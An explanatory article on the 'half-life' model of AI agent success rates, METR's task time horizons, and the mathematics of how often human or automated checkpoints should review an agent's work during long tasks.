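# Constant failure rates in AI agents and the value of human checkpoints during long tasks

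## What does it mean for an AI agent to have a half-life?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents complete short tasks far more reliably than long ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that each agent has a roughly fixed chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by the time a person would need to do the same work. The agent's half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, describes this decline: it is the length of task at which the agent's chance of success falls to one half. At a checkpoint during a task, someone or something reviews the work and either accepts it or sends it back. If the chance of failure is the same in every stretch of work, then a task that an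 agent would almost never finish unattended is made up of shorter stretches that it often gets right, and a reviewer who catches a bad stretch needs to send back only that stretch.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Ord's data came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

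METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded (an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). For 21 tasks, METR had to estimate the time instead. Human time, written L below, means this length, the time a skilled person needs for a task.

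Next come the agents. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results,

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β),

where p is the chance of success, β sets how steeply it falls as tasks lengthen, and H is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This H is the agent's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

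METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its measurements, warns against reading a horizon as the time that an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also would not count a set of separate problems as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up and work in parallel.

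These people are also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

### From a constant hazard to a half-life

Ord borrowed his mathematics from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. A survival curve, S(L), gives the chance that an agent has not yet failed after doing work that would take a person time L. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance that the agent fails in the next small unit of work, given that it has not failed so far.

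Suppose that λ is the same throughout. To get from L to L + dL, an agent must first reach L and then survive the small extra stretch, so

S(L + dL) = S(L) × (1 − λ dL).

This rearranges to dS/dL = −λS. The only curve that obeys this equation and starts from certainty, S(0) = 1, is S(L) = e^(−λL). Setting S to one half gives the half-life, h = ln 2 / λ, and with it a more convenient form of the same curve:

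S(L) = e^(−λL) = 2^(−L/h).

This is the constant-hazard model. Under it, an agent's half-life and its 50% time horizon are the same number. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, λ is 0.693 per hour, or a little over a 1.1% chance of failure in each minute of human time. Its prospects on longer tasks worsen quickly:

| Human time for the task | Length in half-lives | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
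| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 25% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 6% |
| 8 hours | 8 | 0.4% |

With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon, meaning that it completes a day's work half the time, would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

The same formula gives horizons for higher success rates. An agent with half-life h succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32 of the half-life for 80% success and 0.0145 of it for 99%. If the half-life is one hour, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the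 50% horizon does. Nobody has checked the formula at such high success rates on METR's tasks. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### Ord's case for a constant rate

Ord proposed that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If a task has N equal parts, and an agent gets each part right with probability q regardless of the others, then it completes the task with probability q^N, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. The parts need not be equal, or even identifiable. On Ord's account, an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is described as one block or as six blocks of ten minutes, because that chance depends on the total time a human would need.

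A mistake that the agent repairs does not make the task fail, so λ reflects only the errors it leaves uncorrected. Ord therefore took a good fit to a constant failure rate as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues reviewed partly support this. Of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed. Of 32 failed runs by o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, only two did, while 16 ended because the agent gave up too early. Giving up is not obviously an error at a single step, and it might well become more likely as a task goes on.

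A constant hazard also makes the agent memoryless, meaning that its past has no bearing on its chance of failing next. An agent that has worked soundly through seven hours of a task is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as one that has just started. This is normal for radioactive atoms but, as Ord noted, odd for something that reasons, since one might expect an agent either to benefit from what it has learned during the task or to lose track of what it was doing.

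As evidence, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. Overall they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He favored his curves as simpler, because they have one adjustable number and METR's have two. He ran no formal statistical comparison but said that someone should. He also compared the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while a constant hazard implies 0.32. Ord judged this close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues put 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, a range entirely below 0.32. This suggests that the success rate drops faster than an exponential on short tasks and more slowly on long ones.

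The difference matters most for long tasks. METR's formula with β = 1 reproduces the ratio of 0.25, and it gives an agent a chance of one in nine on a task eight times its horizon, where the constant-hazard model gives one in 256. (Ord himself changed his mind about the constant rate in 2026.)

People seemed to follow a different curve. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then put them well below 10% on 12-hour tasks, yet they were still above 20%. People may be better at going back to correct a subtask that went wrong, which would point to a real weakness in current agents. Ord also offered the more mundane explanation that the human curve pools people of differing ability. Suppose half the members of a group have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of eight hours. The group reaches 50% success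 at about 2.4 hours. A single half-life of 2.4 hours would leave 10% success at eight hours, but the group manages 25%, because by then nearly all the successes come from its stronger half.

The test conditions may also have shaped the human curve. According to a blog review with the same title as the METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people could fail by giving up or by running out of time after eight hours, whereas the agents had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well either recovers from mistakes.

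Ord applied the pooling argument to his own model too. Some tasks are probably harder per minute than others, and averaging over them would produce a curve with a thicker tail than an exponential, even if the hazard were constant within each task. He claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant for one suite of tasks, which could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and had few limits on resources. He left open whether this held elsewhere.

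### Failure per step and failure per minute

The hazard in this model is a rate per minute of human time, so two agents with the same half-life can fail at different rates per action. For example, if both have a half-life of one hour, an agent that needs 120 actions to do what takes a person an hour fails on about 0.6% of its actions, while one that needs only 30 fails on about 2.3%. METR's method would give both the same horizon. An agent can thus lengthen its half-life by making fewer errors per action or by needing fewer actions, and METR reports that agents often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error.

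A fixed chance of failure per action produces a fixed hazard per human minute only if short and long tasks require about the same number of actions per human minute. There is some reason to doubt that human minutes are this uniform. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily elsewhere. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of half-hour ones, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that tasks of these two lengths are nearly equally difficult.

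### Horizons and doubling times in late 2026

Time horizons have grown a great deal since Ord wrote. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger task suite, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down into 157 general tasks, five research-engineering problems and 66 software actions that take under a minute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth on the new suite at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

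By then, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best agents. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR stressed publicly that the estimate was extremely noisy. The method needs tasks that an agent mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly completes. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate the horizon, where its success curve crosses 50%. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The larger suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In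 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new evaluations in its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats press figures from the same update, which put the task length for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at about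 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and come without a stated success rate, so they are a rough guide at best.

Time horizons are much shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data released by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, since METR found that contractors take up to 18 times as long as people who know the code, but even a factor of 18 would not close it. If the constant-hazard model held for this work, Naam's estimates would correspond to half-lives of about 28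 minutes at Google and 50 minutes at OpenAI.

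## How could checking partway rescue a long task, and how often should one check?

Dividing a long task into parts does not by itself make an agent more likely to finish it, at least if the agent's hazard rate is constant. Suppose an agent with a half-life of one hour splits an eight-hour task into one-hour segments and works through them unattended. It has an even chance of completing each segment, so its chance of completing all eight is (1/2)^8, or one in 256, the same as if it had not divided the task.

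A long task is more likely to succeed when someone reviews each segment and sends back the bad ones before the agent builds on them. The improvement is easiest to see under three generous assumptions: the reviewer accepts every sound segment and rejects every flawed one; after a rejection, the agent returns to the last accepted state without using any time or resources; and each new attempt at a segment has the same chance of success as the one before, whatever went wrong earlier.

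### Expected work with and without checks

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. In an unchecked run, the reviewer sees only the finished task. An agent that has made a mistake without noticing it carries on to the end, so every attempt uses up the full length L, and a rejection means starting again from zero. Since p = e^(−λL), the expected amount of agent work is

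W(unchecked) = L × e^(λL).

In a checked run, the same reasoning applies to each segment separately. A segment of length τ takes e^(λτ) attempts on average, and a task of length L contains L/τ segments, so

W(checked) = (L/τ) × τ × e^(λτ) = L × e^(λτ).

The two formulas differ only in the exponent, which contains the length of the whole task in one and the length of a segment in the other. The results below are for the eight-hour task and the one-hour half-life, with all work measured in human time.

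| Review after every | Attempts per segment | Expected agent work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (finished task only) | 256 | 2,048 hours |
| 4 hours | 16 | 128 hours |
| 2 hours | 4 | 32 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 | 16 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1.41 | 11.3 hours |
| 15 minutes | 1.19 | 9.5 hours |

One extra review at the halfway point cuts the expected work by 94%. Each further review saves less, because no schedule can bring the total below the eight hours the task itself takes. Without checks, expected work grows exponentially with the length of the task, but with hourly checks it grows only in proportion to the length. A 16-hour task would therefore take more than a million hours unchecked and 32 hours with hourly checks.

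The total working time is also usually fairly close to the 16-hour average. With hourly checks, it has a standard deviation of four hours, and the agent finishes within 24 hours of work about 97% of the time.

Hourly checks save time by stopping bad runs early and by keeping good work. To separate the two effects, suppose a reviewer checks the work every hour but has no saved state to return to, so any bad hour sends the agent back to the beginning. The agent then needs eight good hours in a row, which takes 510 hours on average, just as it takes an average of 510 coin tosses to get eight heads in a row. Early detection therefore cuts the work from 2,048 hours to 510, and keeping the accepted segments cuts it from 510 to 16.

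Checking saves much less work on short tasks. If the task takes only one hour, an unchecked run needs two hours of work on average, and a run with one check in the middle needs 1.4. Even continuous checking could at most halve the work.

All these figures assume that each retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Suppose instead that the agent's 50% success rate on one-hour segments means it always gets half of them right and always gets the other half wrong. Retrying would then be useless, and the agent would complete the eight-hour task one time in 256 with or without checks. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon lie somewhere between these extremes. A reviewer who keeps rejecting the same segment at least knows where the agent is stuck, but must then explain the mistake, do the segment themselves or give up. The formula doesn't account for any of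 these options.

### Simon's two watchmakers

The argument is much older than AI agents. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. Customers kept telephoning them. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch to take a call, it fell to pieces and he had to start again. Hora built stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger one, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he took a call, he lost only the small assembly he was working on, so he prospered while Tempus lost his shop.

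Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without an interruption only about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000), and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work each time he is interrupted. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he finishes about nine out of ten attempts and loses about five parts' worth of work per interruption. Simon multiplied the ratios between the two men's figures and concluded that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

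The true ratio is about half that. Simon counted five parts for every attempt Hora makes, although most of Hora's attempts succeed and so take the full ten. If every part added is counted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of nearly 2,000. The correction doesn't change Simon's conclusion, but the ratio is very sensitive to the interruption rate. With a 0.1% chance of interruption per part, Tempus finishes 37% of his attempts and needs only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Hora's method also has a small fixed overhead, since even without interruptions he makes 1,110 additions per watch and Tempus makes 1,000.

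Simon wanted to explain why complex things in nature so often consist of parts within parts. He argued that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on the number of stable intermediate forms, though he warned against taking his numerical estimate seriously. For agents, an accepted segment corresponds to a stable subassembly. The analogy is weaker when it comes to noticing failure, because it is obvious when a watch has fallen to pieces, while an agent's faulty segment can look much like a sound one.

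### Checkpointing in computing

People who ran long jobs on mainframe computers faced Tempus's problem, and they solved it by periodically saving checkpoints, each with enough information to restart the job from that point. In 1974, Young observed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that operators were choosing the interval between checkpoints by rules of thumb with no real justification, and he worked out a better way to choose it.

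His result follows from a simple balance. If each save takes time c, then saving after every stretch τ costs c/τ for each unit of useful work. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and each destroys half an interval's work on average, they cost λτ/2. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and raise the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

τ = √(2c/λ).

Young applied this to an IBM 360/50 installation he knew, which had about 14.7 hours between failures and needed 15 seconds for a save. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. Because the interval is proportional to the square root of each of these times, a machine that failed four times as often would need saves only twice as often.

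Like Ord, Young assumed a constant hazard. He knew that real failures clustered, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't", but he treated them as random to get a usable formula.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when saving takes a large part of the time between failures. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) derives a more exact version that allows for several failures in one interval and for failures during a restart. For a job that needed 500 hours of computing and five minutes per save, Daly's model put the best interval at 117 minutes if failures came once a day on average, 57 minutes if they came every six hours, and 9.1 minutes if they came every quarter of an hour. In the last case, Young's formula gives 12.2 minutes. Daly also found that the time needed to restart after a failure lengthens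 the job but doesn't change the best interval. The square-root rule remains in use, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives it again from the average time lost.

Young also assumed that an operator learns of a failure at about the moment it happens. This is harder to apply to agents, because an agent with a mistaken belief about the code keeps working, while a crashed job stops. If agents' errors were as immediately obvious as crashes, the eight-hour task with a saved state every hour would take 11.5 hours of work on average. It takes 16 when errors stay hidden until the next review, because the agent finishes each segment even after making an error in it. Saving without reviewing also does little against hidden errors, since the saved copy may already contain one.

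Computer scientists have studied the same problem as "silent errors", which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a mainly theoretical study of what it costs to run language-model agents, traces its rule for agents to this literature. A silent error wastes the whole segment instead of half of it, so the loss from failures is λτ where Young had λτ/2. The best interval becomes roughly √(c/λ), shorter than Young's by a factor of √2.

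The meaning of c also changes. Young used it for the time needed to write data to storage. An agent's files are usually easy to copy, so c is now mostly the effort of having someone or something judge the work.

### The best interval when each check has a price

Let c be the cost of one review, measured in minutes of agent work. Suppose an agent costs five cents for each minute of human time it replaces, and a reviewer costs a dollar a minute. A five-minute review then costs as much as 100 minutes of agent work, so c = 100. If instead a minute of the reviewer's time counts the same as a minute of agent work, c = 5.

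Every attempt at a segment now costs τ + c, because the reviewer must look at the bad attempts as well as the good ones. With e^(λτ) attempts per segment and L/τ segments, the expected total is

T(τ) = (L/τ) × (τ + c) × e^(λτ).

To find the minimum, take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to τ to zero. This gives λ = c / (τ(τ + c)), or

τ² + cτ = c/λ,

and the positive solution of this quadratic is

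τ* = ½ (√(c² + 4c/λ) − c).

The length of the task has dropped out. An agent that needs a check every 18 minutes on an eight-hour task needs one every 18 minutes on an eighty-hour task as well, apart from rounding to a whole number of segments. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the formula gives these values:

| Cost of one check (minutes of agent work) | Best interval | Total cost of the 8-hour task | Total if only the finished task is reviewed |
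|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 minutes | 9.9 hours | 2,052 hours |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 12.6 hours | 2,069 hours |
| 20 | 33 minutes | 18.8 hours | 2,133 hours |
| 100 | 56 minutes | 42.6 hours | 2,475 hours |
| 1,000 | 80 minutes | 272 hours | 6,315 hours |

The checking interval doesn't need to be precise. With c = 5, the total is 13.5 hours when checking every 10 minutes and 13.2 hours when checking every 30 minutes, compared with 12.6 hours at the optimum. This tolerance is useful because nobody knows an agent's half-life on a particular job with much precision.

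Making checks 200 times dearer, from 5 to 1,000, only stretches the interval from 18 minutes to 80. In fact there is a ceiling. The condition for the minimum can be rearranged as

τ* = (1/λ) × c/(τ* + c),

and since the last fraction is always below one, τ* is always below 1/λ. That is 1.44 half-lives, or 87 minutes for an agent with a half-life of an hour. A segment of this length succeeds 37% of the time. Daly's interval has a matching limit: it levels off at the average time between failures once a save costs twice that time or more.

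Even very time-consuming reviews do not justify very long unattended stretches, because failed segments need reviewing too. The expected number of reviews is (L/τ) × e^(λτ). Longer segments mean fewer scheduled reviews but more repeat reviews after failures, and the total rises once segments are longer than 1/λ. For the eight-hour task, the minimum is about 15 reviews. Hourly and two-hourly checks both need 16, four-hourly checks need 32, and checking only the finished task needs 256 on average. If the agent must produce a sound result, leaving out the checkpoints therefore takes more of the reviewer's time as well as the agent's.

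### Costs that grow with the amount to read

A fixed c suits a review that takes the same effort however much work precedes it, such as running a test on the final output. Reading is different, since twice as much code takes roughly twice as long to read. Let ρ be the reading cost, the human time spent reviewing work as a fraction of the human time needed to do it, and let each minute of the reviewer's time cost w times as much as a minute of agent work. If reading is the only cost, a review of a segment costs wρτ, and the total becomes

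T(τ) = L × (1 + wρ) × e^(λτ).

This always rises with τ, so it is best to check as often as possible, after every step if the work has steps. The reviewer has to read everything at least once on any schedule, and longer segments only add rereading. Zhao and colleagues reached the same result for agents that work in discrete steps.

Human reviews probably have both kinds of cost. A person called to a checkpoint has to put down other work, recall the task and find the right files before reading anything. Zhao and colleagues showed that the original rule still holds for such mixed costs if one divides the fixed part by one plus the proportional part. Suppose that a reviewer takes one minute to get oriented and then reads the work ten times as fast as a person could do it (ρ = 0.1), and that the reviewer's time is 20 times as expensive as the agent's (w = 20). The fixed part is then equivalent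 to 20 minutes of agent work, and if it were the only cost, the best interval between checks would be 33 minutes. The proportional part is wρ = 2, so the effective fixed cost is 20/3, or 6.7 minutes, and the best interval falls to 21 minutes. Each review then takes about three minutes.

Checks can still be expensive and slow when a language model does them instead of a person. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using models to verify a single output, including critique and revision, voting among several answers, and debate. Compared with running the task unverified, verification multiplied the cost by up to 53.2 and the waiting time by up to 28.9. More expensive methods were not reliably more accurate. To reduce the waiting, Sherlock lets later steps start while the check is still running, and rolls them back to the last verified output if the check fails.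 This discards some work, but it cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check to finish.

Crude checks can also reduce the need for more thorough ones. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent has a 1,020-step task and gets 5% of the steps wrong. A perfect check of a whole segment uses as much compute as two model calls. Used alone, it is worth applying every five steps, and the task takes the equivalent of 1.81 calls per step. Suppose a crude check, using a fifth of a call, is added after every step. It lets through 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The error rate among the steps that pass falls from 5% to about 0.06%, so the perfect check is needed only every 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41 calls per step. If the perfect check represents a person's review and the crude one an automated test, the person reviews the work about a tenth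 as often.

### Whether the checks should be evenly spaced

With a constant hazard, even spacing is best. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, two segments of an hour each take four hours of work in total. Moving the check so that the segments last 30 and 90 minutes raises this to 4.95 hours, because the longer segment fails more often and costs more each time. (Where the hazard changes as a run proceeds, the checks should bunch up in the risky stretches.)

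Ro and colleagues found that errors do more damage at some steps than at others, which is a reason to space checks unevenly. They modelled workflows as graphs of separate model calls, introduced faults, and recorded how far each fault corrupted the final answer. Across more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 execution traces, faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Their system, Sherlock, therefore checks the last step first, then the opening one, and uses any remaining budget on middle steps, starting with those that combine the most inputs.

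This fits poorly with Ord's picture of a chain in which failing any one link fails the whole. If later steps repair many of the errors in the middle, a reviewer who sends back every faulty middle segment spends effort on some mistakes that later steps would have fixed anyway. But the finding comes from benchmark problems split among separate model calls, and it may not hold for a single agent that spends hours building on its own earlier work.

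### A test of the law on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues derived the same law in steps instead of minutes. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a perfect check of cost c follows every k steps, the expected cost of n steps is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k),

with costs measured in model calls. The best interval is the earlier formula for τ* with −ln(1 − ε) in place of λ.

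In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps. Each step multiplied the current number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits of the result. An error in any step made the final number wrong. On calibration chains, the model erred on 4.9% of steps, which implies a 44.8% chance of completing all 16 correctly without a check. On a separate set of 100 chains, it got 51 right.

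The researchers fixed their predictions before running new chains with checks. The number of attempts that each segment needed came out close to the forecast:

| Steps between checks | Predicted attempts per segment | Measured attempts per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

When each check counted as one model call, the formula predicted that checking every four steps would take 24.4 calls per chain, and the actual figure was 24.2 (95% interval 22.3 to 26.3). By the same formula, checking only at the end would take about 38. Zhao and colleagues also counted each check as 4 calls and as 16. Of the intervals tested, the one that took the fewest calls was four steps when a check counted as one call, eight steps when it counted as 4, and 16 steps when it counted as 16, all as predicted. The last result was close, since the formula puts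 the totals for intervals of eight and 16 steps within half a percent of each other when a check counts as 16 calls.

A further trial compared checkpoints with other ways of making the model reliable, such as taking a vote among repeated answers or checking every step individually. The aim was to keep failures below 10% with as few model calls as possible. A rule fixed in advance chose a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once. It used an average of 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast and the fewest of any policy that met the target.

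The checker in these experiments was a computer program, and the task was synthetic. Because the constants in each chain were known, the program could combine a segment's steps into a single calculation and compare the model's number with the correct one. A person reviewing half-finished software has no such answer to compare against. When comparing policies, Zhao and colleagues assigned each check a notional value of 0.874 model calls, based on the tokens used to ask the model itself for a yes-or-no verdict. The experiment provides good evidence that the arithmetic of retries works when its assumptions hold, but little evidence about whether they hold in ordinary work.

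The chains were also short when measured in half-lives. At an error rate of 4.9% per step, GPT-6 Astra has a half-life of about 14 steps, so a chain of 16 is 1.16 half-lives long. At that length, no checkpoint schedule could have saved much more than half the work. The large savings in the eight-hour example come at eight half-lives, or about 110 steps for this model, which is longer than any chain in the experiment.

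The predicted costs held up even though the law assumes a constant hazard and GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. Zhao and colleagues also proved that if the hazard varies but stays between two bounds, including after every reset, the expected cost lies between the costs that the law gives for those bounds.

A second experiment used more natural material: chains of 16 competition-style mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next problem. A language model served as the checker, accepting or rejecting each step. GPT-6 Astra solved all 70 chains when it received the problems one at a time and each step was checked. It reached the right final answer on 67 when it worked step by step with its full history but no checker, and on 65 when it received the whole chain in a single call. The checked version also gave the model less to read at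 each step than the version with the full history, so the three-chain difference between them cannot be attributed entirely to the checks.

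## Does the half-life model fit the data on task length?

Ord had said that someone should compare his exponential curve formally with the alternatives. Hamilton (2026) took this up in a January blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. Peto's paradox is that a blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, and lives longer, but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Hamilton wondered whether AI agents might also become less prone to failure the longer they work.

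### Weibull curves and a falling hazard

Hamilton fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which have one more adjustable number than an exponential. For an agent with a 50% time horizon h, the Weibull curve is

S(L) = 2^(−(L/h)^κ).

The shape parameter, κ, determines how the hazard rate changes with task length, L. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. As L grows, the hazard falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With κ = 0.6, for example, each doubling of L lowers the hazard by about 24%.

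Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model and for the human testers. It was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. He took this to mean that agents get better as they work rather than accumulating errors, and he found it reassuring. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but κ showed no clear relation to capability. When METR released new data, Hamilton reran the analysis with Claude Opus included and got similar results.

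Ord accepted the result on 4 February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explained that he was convinced because κ was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends. He described the models' κ values as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models.

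Whether κ is 0.6 or 0.9 makes a large difference. The table compares four curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last is the log-logistic curve that METR uses, with its slope β set to 1.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
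| 2 hours | 25% | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 1.1% | 9% | 11% |
| Length at which success is 99% | 52 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

For a given horizon, a lower κ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. With the human κ of 0.37, the same one-hour horizon would imply 22% success on eight-hour tasks. Ord still saw an important difference between people and agents, but pooling testers of differing ability would also produce a lower κ.

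Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to that of humans, would produce this pattern, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of the other agents. Ord thought the cause might be noise, since there is little data on any one model.

### Two curves that fit equally well

In the table, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve are within six percentage points of each other at every length from 15 minutes to eight hours, but their horizons at 99% success differ by a factor of 12. The fitted curves show the same pattern. Using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the log-logistic for seven. The two curves agreed closely between 20% and 80% success, but at very high success rates the Weibull horizons were 10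 to 100 times shorter. Ord gave the difference at 99% as a factor of 20. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he thought it more plausible a priori, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

More data of the same kind would not easily settle the question. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, ideally independent of one another, and METR has 228 tasks in total.

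The statistician Alexander Barry repeated the comparison in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the omitted results. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did best, though the Weibull and most other versions of the log-logistic did about as well. If a single slope predicts better than separate ones, much of the apparent difference in steepness between agents is probably noise, possibly including part of Hamilton's spread from 0.6 to 0.9.

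Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and Barry also showed that a few such failures can greatly affect the fitted curve. When he changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the edits only improved its record.

Such failures offer another explanation for a κ below 1. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour, but also misreads the instructions on one task in 20, regardless of length. It then succeeds on 94% of one-minute tasks, the same rate that a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives. The agent matches the curve there because it has an extra way to fail at the start, not because its hazard falls as it works. This can explain the results on short tasks, but not the unexpectedly high success on long ones.

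### Why a curve across tasks cannot show how one task unfolds

The results for the longest tasks may have a different explanation. METR measured success at 15 minutes and at eight hours on different tasks, so a curve through both shows how success differs between short and long tasks. It shows how the risk of failure changes during a single task only if the tasks are otherwise alike. Ord had already warned that pooling unequal tasks could create a false decline in that risk.

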